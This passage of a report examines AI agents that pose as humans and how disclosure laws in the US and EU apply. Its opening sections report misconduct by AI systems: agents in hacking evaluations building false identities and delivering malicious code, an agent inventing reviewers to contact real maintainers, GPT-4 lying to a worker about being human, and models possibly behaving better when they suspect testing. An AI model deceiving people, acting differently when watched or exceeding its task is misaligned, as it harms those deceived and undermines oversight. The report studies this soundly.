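Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while none of the other six did so in more than 8%. Some models took the earlier step of creating a false identity without completing the attack. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 created one in 54 of 200 runs (27%) but went on to influence a human reviewer in only 11.

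When Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 stopped short of an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up because it couldn't open an email account or pass GitHub's sign-up check. Some of these agents therefore failed to pose as people because they couldn't open accounts, and they might do it more often where accounts are easier to open.

Newer Anthropic models attacked rarely or never, but they may have behaved better because they suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were made up.

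Documented cases outside simulations are much rarer. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that their models had broken into real systems during tests, but AISI noted that neither company's incidents involved deceiving people, according to The Record. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, had documented earlier deception, but it was aimed at automated graders. AISI's case is therefore the clearest evidence from 2026 of an agent posing as a human on its own initiative, and it comes mainly from one run.

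### GPT-4 and the hired worker

An older and much better-known case appears in OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4, a document on the model's risks. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested an early version of the model. It needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model said it was not, and that a vision impairment made the images hard to see. The worker then solved the puzzle.

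Many retellings implied that GPT-4 had thought of hiring someone and done so by itself. Mitchell disputed this in a blog post a few months later, using details that the Alignment Research Center had published. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit, and people had carried out steps on the web for the model, which couldn't browse. But the model seems to have come up with the lie itself. When asked to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse.

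The Mythos 5 agent chose its target, opened the accounts and wrote to the maintainers itself, without any of this help. In August AISI said it wanted METR to review the incident independently, and AISI was sharing the transcripts by the time Järviniemi and colleagues published their findings.

AISI says goal-directed deception was "largely theoretical" until recently. That is a fair description of a sustained campaign with several false identities, but developers had known since the 2023 test that a model might lie about being human to get past an obstacle.

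### Who is responsible if nobody meant to deceive?

Some disclosure laws, such as California's, apply only to someone who uses a bot with intent to mislead. No one in the July incident clearly fits that description. AISI's researchers wanted to measure hacking ability, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic wanted the model to invent software reviewers. The model's plan to delay a post so that it would look independent would be strong evidence of intent if a human had written it, but the law doesn't treat software as a person who can have intentions.

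Criminal law has the same problem. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, a person commits the basic offence only if they know that the access is unauthorised. The Record asked the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences under the Act, but got no immediate answer.

A rule that depends on intent could also reward people for not checking what their agents say. A company that gives an agent a vague goal and never reads its messages can truthfully say it didn't mean to mislead anyone. It loses that excuse if it reads the messages, sees the agent posing as a person, and lets it continue.

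An alternative is to ask who failed to take reasonable care. In the July incident, the strongest case is against the tester, AISI. It allowed internet access, wrote the faulty instructions and had no system for watching the agents in real time. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm only after the agent had contacted real people. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." AISI's best defence is that open internet access was common practice in such tests. That defence will be much weaker for the next tester, because they can read AISI's report.

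Anthropic, the provider, also has some responsibility, because it trained the model and is the only party that can retrain it. The readiness to invent people came from the model. Anthropic's filters might well have stopped the attack if AISI had not switched them off, but they would only have blocked what the model tried to do.

Outside tests, neither the provider nor the person who sends the agent out is clearly responsible for what it does. When Maria's assistant poses as her to get her back into her account, it is pursuing her goal, but she didn't tell it to lie and may never learn that it did. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar case in Australia, though with no known impersonation. An agent that was supposed to book a place in an early gym class hacked the gym's system and cancelled another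 customer's reservation. The security expert Bruce Schneier called this "genie-like behavior", because the wish comes true in a way the user didn't expect.

It would be harsh to hold Maria responsible for a lie she had no practical way to prevent. The provider could have trained the assistant not to claim to be her, and tested whether the training worked. A business that deploys agents can do more than Maria to prevent such lies, because it can restrict what the agents do and keep and check records of their calls. It also profits from the calls, so it is reasonable to hold it responsible for them.

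Martin is wary of passing a new law after every incident, and thinks better monitoring and clearer civil liability may be enough to deal with failures in testing. For agents in general use, Martin wants a system that holds people accountable for what their agents do, because people build the agents and give them their tasks.

If the law required disclosure regardless of intent, the emails that the project's maintainers received from an AI under human names would be enough to show that someone had broken the rule. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether the duty fell on AISI, which ran the agent, or Anthropic, which built the model.

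## What do disclosure laws require, and of whom?

The EU puts the duty to disclose on whoever develops an AI system, while American states mostly put it on the business that uses one to deal with customers. Neither approach fits well when a thief uses an AI agent to call a help desk. The state laws mainly protect consumers, not the worker who answers the phone. The EU law does protect the worker, but the duty may fall on a developer who knows nothing about the call.

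Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, though many concern matters such as age checks and advertising.

### California's BOT Act

California's BOT Act has been in force since July 2019. Its main provision, *California § 17941* (2018), prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. The ban applies only if the user is also trying to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote, so it is not a general ban on posing as human. Clearly disclosing that the bot is a bot is a complete defence.

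Lying about being human is therefore not enough to break the law. A shop could give its chatbot a human name and photograph and, if everything the chatbot said about the goods was true, argue that it had deceived nobody about the content.

The definitions in *Business and Professions Code section 17940* narrow the Act further. A bot is an automated online account where all or almost all of the actions are not a person's, and "online" means on a public-facing website or app. The law firm Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) gives a spam Twitter account as an example. A telephone line is neither a website nor an app, so an ordinary call from a voice agent almost certainly falls outside the Act. So does a message on a company's internal support portal, because it isn't public-facing.

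The bill was originally broader. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018) describes a version that would have applied to undisclosed bots used with intent to mislead Californians and would have required large platforms to investigate bots that users reported. The final law exempts the platforms' service providers.

The Act sets no penalty of its own. Prosecutors must rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, according to the compliance guide *Disclosure Requirements*. People who lost money through a violation can also sue under that law.

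### The bill that would have widened it

AB 410, a bill by Assembly member Lori Wilson, would have removed most of these limits. It would have covered any autonomous bot that a reasonable person could take for a human. Whoever used one would have had to make sure it disclosed what it was at first contact, answered truthfully if asked, and didn't otherwise mislead people about its identity. The user's intent and purpose would no longer have mattered.

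The Assembly passed the bill 77–2 in June 2025, and a Senate committee approved it 13–0 in July. The Senate Appropriations Committee then held it back on 29 August, according to CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025), and it went no further before the two-year session ended. The committee's staff had warned of "potentially significant costs" to the courts from cases over the bill's $1,000 penalty, which may be why the committee held it back.

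The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, raised a different objection, arguing that a disclosure rule for all bots, not just malicious or deceptive ones, would violate the First Amendment because people use bots to express themselves. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) calls this debatable. Courts generally review disclosure rules less strictly than limits on what people may say, and the bill would have let a bot talk about anything as long as it disclosed that it was a bot. The committee's staff also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion, in a 2024 Supreme Court case, that constitutional protection may weaken as an AI's output moves further from any human's choices. The staff conceded that some bots may follow one person's message so closely that the rule would affect that person's own speech.

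This argument helps explain the BOT Act's narrow scope. A law against deceiving people to make a sale is easier to defend in court than a law against every undisclosed bot, but it does not cover most impersonation.

The staff wrote that "bad actors likely would not disclose that they are a bot," but they hoped that disclosures by everyone else would make consumers more alert.

### Utah, Maine and California's new customer-service law

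Utah passed the first state law aimed specifically at generative AI in March 2024, according to Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law*, and cut it back a year later. Under the current text of Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction has to disclose it only if the customer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether they are dealing with a human or an AI.

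That is a demanding trigger, since most people in *RealityTest* didn't ask directly.

Utah has a stricter rule for licensed professionals, who must disclose their use of AI without being asked when it handles a high-risk part of their service, such as collecting health data or giving legal advice. In a spoken conversation, they must disclose it aloud at the start. Any business or professional can avoid enforcement over disclosure by having the AI identify itself as AI at the start and throughout the interaction.

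Utah's law also addresses part of the problem raised by the July incident. A business accused of breaking the state's consumer laws can't defend itself by arguing that the AI made the unlawful statement. If a company's AI agent invents a human colleague to close a sale, the company is as responsible for the lie as if an employee had told it.

Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025), in force since September 2025, requires disclosure even if the consumer doesn't ask. It forbids anyone to use a chatbot "or any other computer technology" in trade with a consumer in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing they are dealing with a human, unless the consumer gets a clear notice. A violation doesn't require intent. The definition of a chatbot covers spoken as well as written conversation, so the law also applies to what the law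 firm Verrill (2025) calls "callbots".

A Maine business doesn't have to disclose its bot if the bot wouldn't fool a reasonable consumer. Verrill expects many companies to disclose in every case to avoid making that judgement. The attorney general enforces the law, and penalties can reach $1,000 according to CompliancePoint's *Maine's New AI Transparency Law*. Consumers who lose money on a purchase can also sue under the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act.

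California will have a similar rule for big companies from 1 January 2027 under AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), the law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue. They may not represent a customer-service chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. The disclosure must be in the medium the chatbot uses, so a notice on the website won't cover a voice agent on the phone. This closes the gap that *Disclosure By Design* pointed out, at least for companies of this size.

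Deception was not the main reason for the law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) opens with the observation that chatbots are increasingly common "and everybody hates them". A communications workers' union sponsored the bill, and most of its text concerns a customer's right to reach a human, normally within 15 minutes or by appointment.

The exceptions show that the disclosure requirement is far from a security measure. It exempts hospitals, credit-reporting agencies, and some regulated phone and water services. It also exempts "exclusive business lines", which only employees or other businesses use. A company's internal help desk is a clear example.

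### Companion chatbots

Another group of laws covers chatbots that people use for company. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws of twelve states. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

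All twelve laws require the provider to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI. Some require this once, at the start, and others require reminders during long conversations. California's requirement applies only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human. Washington's law goes furthest, because providers must also prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user. Several other states have that rule only for minors.

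The laws of five states (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) apply to any bot that simulates human conversation, a definition that by itself would include a voice agent on a sales call. But every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots used for business purposes. These laws are mainly about lonely or suicidal users, and they require disclosure so that people don't mistake a product for a friend.

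Romance-baiting agents resemble companions under California's definition, which covers an AI that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. The agent that Gressel and colleagues built to study romance-baiting did both for a week. A prosecutor could argue that a fraudster running such an agent in California has to disclose that it is an AI, although the law is plainly aimed at app companies.

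### Artificial voices on the phone

The main federal rule on AI calls requires consent. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) forbids calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" to homes and mobile phones unless the person called has agreed beforehand, with exceptions such as emergencies. In February 2024 the FCC, the US communications regulator, ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act.

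The ruling did not require callers to disclose that they use AI. Callers who use an artificial voice already had to state who was responsible for the call, but a company can satisfy that rule by giving its name. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law deliberately. The TCPA therefore gives many people a reason to enforce it, which most state disclosure laws do not.

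The rule concerns the voice, so it doesn't matter whether an AI or a human chooses the words. A criminal who plays a cloned voice over the phone needs consent, just as a voice agent does.

In August 2024, the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI on every AI-generated call, as The Verge's *The FCC proposes requiring robocallers to disclose when they're using AI* reported. The FCC has apparently not adopted the proposal. In May 2026, Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* still described such a duty as one that a bill, H.R. 1027, would create for robocalls that use AI to emulate a human. A second bill, H.R. 334, would write standards for AI-generated phone messages into law. In 2025, two senators also proposed requiring call-centre agents to disclose whether they are AI and where they are. None of these three congressional proposals has become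 law.

California has a much older rule that comes closer. A business that uses an automatic dialling machine must first have a person come on the line to identify the business, ask whether the recipient agrees to hear a recording, and disclose any artificial voice in it. The legislature wrote this rule for recorded messages. A voice agent generates its sentences during the call, so a company could argue that it plays no recording and doesn't have to make the announcement.

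### The EU's duty on developers

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn, by the time the interaction begins, that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain in detail how the Commission interprets this requirement. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

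This law has the broadest reach of them all. It covers phone calls and emails as well as chat windows, and it covers conversations that the AI starts. It applies even if there is no sale or intent to mislead. It also protects people at work. Where a provider can't predict whom its agent will meet, the Commission wants the agent to disclose that it is an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to deal with a person, including one acting for a company, such as a help-desk worker.

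The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A company therefore counts as a provider if it builds a voice agent for its own use, or if it retrains another firm's system and launches it under its own brand. A company that uses a product it bought without modifying it is only a deployer, and Article 50(1) imposes no duty on deployers.

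A separate paragraph does require deployers to disclose deepfakes, which would normally include a clone of a real person's voice. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from deployers' duties. In the help-desk example, Maria would not have to disclose anything when she sends her assistant to make a call, but the company that made the assistant would have had to build in a disclosure.

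The duty has two express exceptions. The first applies when it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that the other party is an AI. A modern voice agent would rarely qualify, given how often Müller and Choong's players mistook commercial AI voices for real ones. The second covers systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, which might include a police decoy that chats with suspected fraudsters. It doesn't cover a line for the public to report crimes.

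The word "directly" also excludes some cases. If a customer-service worker uses AI to draft answers but checks and sends them personally, the customer is dealing with the worker. A company can't avoid the disclosure requirement by having someone nominally available to step in. Systems built and used solely for scientific research are also exempt, so the Commission would let researchers test whether people can tell a voice agent from a human without telling them which one they are talking to.

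Article 50 does not exempt open-source systems, but it applies to finished systems, not to the models inside them. The developer of an open-weight model has no duty under the article unless that developer also offers a system, such as a chatbot. The Commission only encourages model developers to build in transparency.

A provider that breaks the EU's disclosure rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI新规来了，聊天机器人必须亮明身份* (IT之家, 2026).

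In its guidelines, the Commission wants AI agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting", which no American disclosure law requires. The second disclosure concerns the agent's claim to be authorised. Google's calls to shops already include something like it, but the agent only has to say whom it is acting for, and nobody has to prove it. Article 50(1) mentions only the fact of dealing with an AI, so a court might decide that the Commission has read too much into it.

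China and South Korea also require disclosure and, like the EU, put the duty mainly on the business that supplies the AI. China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require providers to conspicuously label synthetic voices and chatbots that simulate a person if they might confuse the public. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative AI.

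### The main laws compared

| Law | Who must comply | Channel | What triggers the duty | Intent to mislead needed? | Maximum penalty | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's BOT Act | Anyone who uses a bot | Public websites and apps | Deceiving someone to get a sale or a vote | Yes | $2,500 per violation | Public prosecutors; people who lost money |
| California's AB 1609 | Businesses with revenue above $500 million | Customer service, in text or speech | A reasonable person is likely to be misled | No | $5,000, then $10,000 for each further violation | Public prosecutors |
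| Utah | Businesses dealing with consumers; licensed professionals | Text, speech or video | A clear question; for professionals, a high-risk interaction | No | $2,500 per violation | Division of Consumer Protection |
| Maine | Anyone trading with a consumer | Text or speech | A reasonable consumer may be misled | No | $1,000 | Attorney general; consumers who lost money |
| Twelve companion-chatbot laws | Providers of companion chatbots | Mostly apps and websites | Use of the chatbot, with variations by state | No | Varies | Varies |
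| TCPA (a consent rule) | Anyone who makes the call | Calls to homes and mobile phones | Use of an artificial voice | No | $500 per call, or $1,500 if deliberate | People who get the calls; public authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers | Any | Direct interaction with a person, unless the AI is obvious | No | €15 million or 3% of turnover | National authorities |

### The thief's call to the help desk

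Suppose a thief's voice agent calls the help desk at Maria's company, gives her name and asks for an MFA reset. The columns below list the conditions for each law to apply to the thief. If any column says "no", that law doesn't cover the call.

| Law | Does it bind the thief? | Does it cover a phone call? | Does it protect a help-desk worker? | Does it cover a request for a reset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
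| California's BOT Act | Yes | No | Yes, in California | No |
| California's AB 1609 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Utah | No | Yes | No | No |
| Maine | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Companion-chatbot laws | No | In some states | No | No |
| TCPA | Yes | Yes | Only on a mobile or home phone | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Only if the thief is also the provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The thief intends to mislead the worker about the caller's identity, which satisfies one element of the BOT Act. But the Act also requires that the communication be online and aim to influence a purchase or a vote, and this is a phone call seeking a password reset. Moving the conversation to a public customer-service chat would meet the online requirement but not the purchase-or-vote requirement. The Act fits a romance-baiting agent much better, because that agent works through a messaging app and ends by selling a fake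 investment.

Of the state laws that apply to phone calls, Maine's comes closest to covering an agent that poses as a human to gain access. It binds any person, covers speech and doesn't require proof of intent. But it doesn't apply when a thief's agent deceives a worker, because the worker isn't acting as a consumer and the thief isn't engaged in trade. An agent that poses as Apple Support to the owner of a stolen phone, as AnonyMousKIT's did, comes closer to being covered. The owner is a consumer, and the attorney general could argue that a fake support call is an offer of a service.

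Utah's law and AB 1609 would not apply to a thief, who is neither a supplier to consumers nor a company with $500 million in revenue. Even if the worker asked clearly and unambiguously whether the caller was an AI, Utah's law would not require the thief's agent to answer truthfully.

The TCPA's consent rule covers calls to home and mobile numbers, so it normally doesn't protect a help desk's office landline. BlackFile's callers often rang employees' personal mobiles. If they had used a voice agent, each of those calls would have been unlawful without the employee's consent, whether or not the agent claimed to be human. The rule also doesn't apply when the victim makes the call, as ATHR's victims do after reading a fake security alert.

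### Who answers for the thief's agent in the EU?

If Maria's company is in the EU, Article 50(1) covers the call because an AI system is interacting directly with a person and it isn't obvious that the caller is an AI. Finding a provider to hold responsible is harder, and depends on where the thief got the agent.

If a thief rents the agent from a commercial platform, as AnonyMousKIT did, the platform is the provider and must make the agent disclose that it is an AI. The thief is a deployer and has no duty under this paragraph. The Commission expects providers to keep people informed for as long as the system is in use, whoever deploys it. Read strictly, that is a problem for the many platforms that leave disclosure to their customers. If a customer can mostly remove a provider's safeguard by typing one sentence, as happened in *RealityTest*, the provider will find it hard to argue that it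 designed the system to inform people.

The Act might still not cover a platform outside the EU. It applies to foreign providers if people in the EU receive their system's output, but the Commission doesn't think unforeseeable or unauthorised use should be enough on its own. A thief's secret use of an American service to call a Dutch help desk may fall into that category.

If the thief buys a criminal product such as ATHR, its seller is the provider. The law very likely applies to the seller, but it may have little effect on someone who advertises on cybercrime networks.

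The thief might instead build the agent from an open-weight model. The model's developer then has no disclosure duty, and the thief becomes the provider. A defence lawyer could argue that the thief isn't a provider, because a provider puts a system into service under its "own name or trademark" and this one operates under Maria's. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would reward the thief for using a false name as well as hiding that the agent is an AI.

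Using a clone of Maria's voice would make the thief liable more simply, because the duty to disclose deepfakes falls on deployers, and a professional thief can't claim the exemption for personal use. The same duty would apply to a human criminal speaking through the clone, as may have happened to Fideuram's chairman. On this point, the rule about synthetic content fits impersonation better than the rule about interaction.

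The Commission demands that an agent name the person it acts for. Oddly, this means a thief's agent would have to tell the help desk that it is an AI and name the thief.

### A company's undisclosed sales agent

The same laws work much better against a legitimate business. For example, a retailer with $1 billion in revenue might use a voice agent to call consumers at home and sell them a warranty. The agent has a human name and a natural voice, and nobody has set it up to disclose that it is an AI.

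In Maine, the retailer breaks the law with the first call that could mislead a reasonable consumer. In California, AB 1609 will apply from January because it covers service to prospective and existing customers in connection with a sale. It defines a customer's residence by their account address, however, so a stranger with no account may be harder to cover. In Utah, the retailer must disclose if the consumer asks. Everywhere in the United States, it needs consent before it calls with an artificial voice. In the EU, the provider should have built the disclosure into the agent before the retailer used it.

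All but two of the laws in the table cover this agent. The exceptions are the companion-chatbot laws, which generally exempt business bots, and the BOT Act, which doesn't cover telephone calls. Even if the agent moved to the retailer's website, a prosecutor using the BOT Act would have to prove that the retailer meant to deceive customers and didn't just forget the disclosure.

The retailer has a known address, revenue to lose and lawyers who read statutes, and the person it calls is a consumer. Much of the protection depends on that last fact. If the same agent called a company's purchasing department to sell printers, Maine's law, Utah's consumer rule and AB 1609 would not apply. The FTC has extended its rules against telemarketing fraud to calls that target businesses, but a truthful sales pitch in an undisclosed AI voice may not count as fraud. In the EU, the buyer would still be entitled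 to know that the caller is an AI.

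## Have disclosure laws been enforced?

California's BOT Act has been in force for more than seven years, but no penalty under it is publicly known. The best-known US penalty involving an AI voice was imposed under a caller ID law. In 2024 the FCC fined a political consultant $6 million for displaying someone else's phone number on calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice. The consultant was still refusing to pay in December 2025.

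### California's BOT Act

A search of the web and news coverage found no state action or private suit that relied on the BOT Act. The search could have missed a complaint in a county court or an unannounced settlement, but lawyers have written about the Act since it passed and would probably have noticed a first case.

One likely reason is that the Act doesn't specify who should enforce it. Stricke's law review article *People v. Robots* explains how someone could still bring a case, either under California's Unfair Competition Law or by suing for fraudulent deceit. Stricke expected cases about sales to have the best chance and suggested adding an explicit enforcement clause. California's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), the failed bill to widen the Act, included a clause naming the attorney general, district attorneys and several kinds of local government lawyer as enforcers.

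The Act also gives prosecutors little that they don't already have. A seller who hides a bot from customers breaks the Act only by also deceiving them about the content of the message. California's consumer laws already forbid that deception, whether a human or a bot does it, so prosecutors can use those laws without proving that the seller used a bot and meant to hide it.

### Older consumer laws and newer disclosure laws

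State attorneys general mostly use older laws against AI companies. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) lists consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws among them. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults, according to WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). California's attorney general sued the company in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). People who open ChatGPT generally know that it is an AI, so requiring OpenAI to tell them would do little to address either complaint.

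A filing by 40 attorneys general in the bankruptcy of Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, concerns conduct closer to impersonation. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes characters on the platform that presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. A user can know that such a character is software and still believe it is qualified to treat them. The states' investigation found potential consumer-protection and privacy violations, and the states are asking for safeguards in any sale of the business.

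It is less clear what authorities have done under the laws of Utah, Maine, New York and the EU. The newest of these laws are too recent for even a complete lack of cases to mean much. The EU's duty on providers has applied only since August 2026, and the FCC took eight months to fine the man behind the Biden calls, even though he had publicly admitted making them. Most of the companion-chatbot laws haven't taken effect yet, and Colorado's attorney general published proposed rules for that state's law only in August, according to Tobey and colleagues.

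### The fake Biden calls

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, 9,581 calls went out to potential voters with a recorded message in what sounded like Biden's voice. It urged them to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that they could not vote in both.

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the plan from emails, company records and an interview with Steve Kramer, the consultant who organised it. Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. A New Orleans magician made the recording, a voice clone rather than a voice agent, for $150 with software from the AI voice company ElevenLabs.

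Kramer also chose a false number for the calls to display. It belonged to the household of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was running a campaign to get voters to write in Biden's name. The message told people to call that number to stop getting calls. The former chair had received 11 calls by about eight o'clock, and spent the rest of the evening and the next day correcting the misinformation.

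An industry group that traces illegal calls followed many of the calls to a carrier, Lingo Telecom. Lingo identified its customer, Life Corporation, which identified a related company, Voice Broadcasting, as the sender. Voice Broadcasting's client was Kramer, who, according to the magician, said that nobody could trace a call with a false number. On 6 February, 16 days after the calls, the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls and told other carriers that they could block Lingo's traffic if it failed to act within 48 hours. Kramer admitted responsibility later that month, three days after the magician spoke to the press.

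### Which rules did the calls break?

The FCC based the fine on the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids knowingly displaying misleading caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC set a base penalty of $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls its staff checked, then doubled it because it judged the conduct intentional, egregious and harmful.

The cloned voice helped show that Kramer meant to deceive people, but a human mimic could have broken the same law with the same false number. Disclosing that the voice was AI-generated would have weakened the evidence of intent, but the number would still have been false. In a statement attached to the order, FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel promoted the agency's separate proposal to make callers disclose AI voices. The agency apparently never adopted it.

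Lingo's violation also concerned the number shown to recipients. Carriers rate calls to tell other carriers how sure they are that the caller may use that number. Lingo gave these calls the highest rating, which made other carriers less likely to detect the false number, according to FCC (2024). The FCC proposed a $2 million fine in May 2024 and settled for $1 million in August. Lingo also agreed to check its customers more thoroughly.

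New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him on all 22 counts in June 2025 (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Kramer admitted organising the calls but testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the voter-suppression law didn't apply because the national party hadn't sanctioned the primary, which made it a meaningless straw poll. They also contested the impersonation charges without needing to dispute that the voice was fake, arguing that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden wasn't a declared candidate in that primary.

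The League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the call also sued. Kramer never responded, so the court accepted their factual allegations as true. U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found violations of four laws:

- the Voting Rights Act, which forbids intimidating or coercing voters;
- the TCPA, the federal law that requires consent for artificial or recorded voices;
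- a New Hampshire law that requires recorded political messages to identify who is sending them and who is paying;
- a New Hampshire law against knowingly misrepresenting the origin of a political call.

The third is a disclosure law, but it requires callers to reveal who is behind a message, not whether they used AI. The TCPA claim didn't depend on AI either, because that Act also covers ordinary recordings.

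The earlier acquittal didn't block the suit, which involved different laws and a lower standard of proof. Each voter was entitled to $2,500, which the court tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. All three had realised the caller wasn't Biden and voted anyway, so liability didn't require the deception to succeed. A judge approved the award on 21 November 2025 and barred Kramer from similar schemes.

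| Proceeding | Defendant | What the rules concern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC fine, 2024 | Kramer | False caller ID | $6 million, unpaid as of December 2025 |
| FCC settlement, 2024 | Lingo Telecom | Vouching for a false caller ID | $1 million |
| Criminal trial, 2025 | Kramer | Voter suppression, impersonating a candidate | Acquitted on all 22 counts |
| Civil suit, 2025 | Kramer | Voter coercion, consent, naming the sender, origin of the call | $22,500 and a court order |

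None of these proceedings depended on Kramer's failure to disclose that the voice was AI-generated. The rules that led to penalties mostly concerned who was calling and whether the recipient had agreed to the call.

### Was the fine collected?

In her statement, Rosenworcel warned robocallers that "we will find you and you will pay." The FCC found and fined Kramer, but he told the Associated Press that he wouldn't pay the fine or the voters' damages, and he called the civil suit a publicity stunt, according to Insurance Journal (2025). No payment or government suit to collect the fine has been reported since.

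Kramer has less reason to pay now than when the FCC fined him. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in a case about AT&T that the FCC's fines don't violate the right to a jury trial, because they aren't binding. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that someone who ignores a fine owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins, in a trial where the FCC's findings carry no weight. The unpaid amount earns no interest before then. The department has five years from the date of the order to sue, which gives it until September 2029 in Kramer's case.

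Lingo had more reason to settle, because a phone company has to keep dealing with the FCC and with other carriers that can refuse its calls.

### Why are cases so hard to bring?

The New Hampshire case was unusually easy to investigate because the calls made national news, the companies involved were in the United States and kept records, and the organiser confessed. An AI agent that makes one call to a help desk leaves investigators much less evidence.

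Proving that a caller was an AI is also much harder than proving that a displayed number was false. Phone companies record which number a call displayed, so the FCC's staff could check 3,000 calls. No comparable record shows whether the caller was a human or an AI. In Kramer's case, investigators had the script, the audio file and the magician's account. A help-desk worker may have only the memory of a voice, and listeners often mistake AI voices for human ones. The operator's records could show whether the caller was an AI, but investigators have to find the operator first.

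The BOT Act itself gives individuals no right to sue, as the law firm Perkins Coie points out, so someone who was deceived but lost no money must rely on a public prosecutor. In New Hampshire, voters who had lost no money could sue because the TCPA and the state's election laws gave them that right. Even so, $7,500 each would hardly have paid for the case, and the advocacy group Free Speech For People helped them.

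At $2,500 per violation, the BOT Act's penalties for 9,581 violations would total almost $24 million. But a prosecutor would have to prove that many violations and then collect the money. An agency with limited staff may reasonably prefer a case that doesn't require it to prove whether a person or a machine was on the line. The FCC also depends on the Justice Department, which has its own priorities, to collect unpaid fines.

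The government still hasn't made Kramer pay, even though he lived in New Orleans and gave interviews. Foreign defendants are even harder to reach. The United States can ask another country to extradite someone charged with a serious crime, as it has with the three men accused of impersonating chief executives. It can't do so over a civil penalty for failing to disclose a bot.

### Free speech

Disclosure laws also raise a dispute over anonymity, besides the Electronic Frontier Foundation's First Amendment objection to AB 410. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. But a bot can disclose that it is a bot without revealing who runs it, so this kind of disclosure threatens anonymity less than New Hampshire's rule about naming the sender. It is also less useful for stopping impersonation, because the person receiving the message still doesn't know whom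 they are dealing with. The Supreme Court has allowed some rules that require speakers to identify themselves, including requirements for political advertisers that it upheld in 2010.

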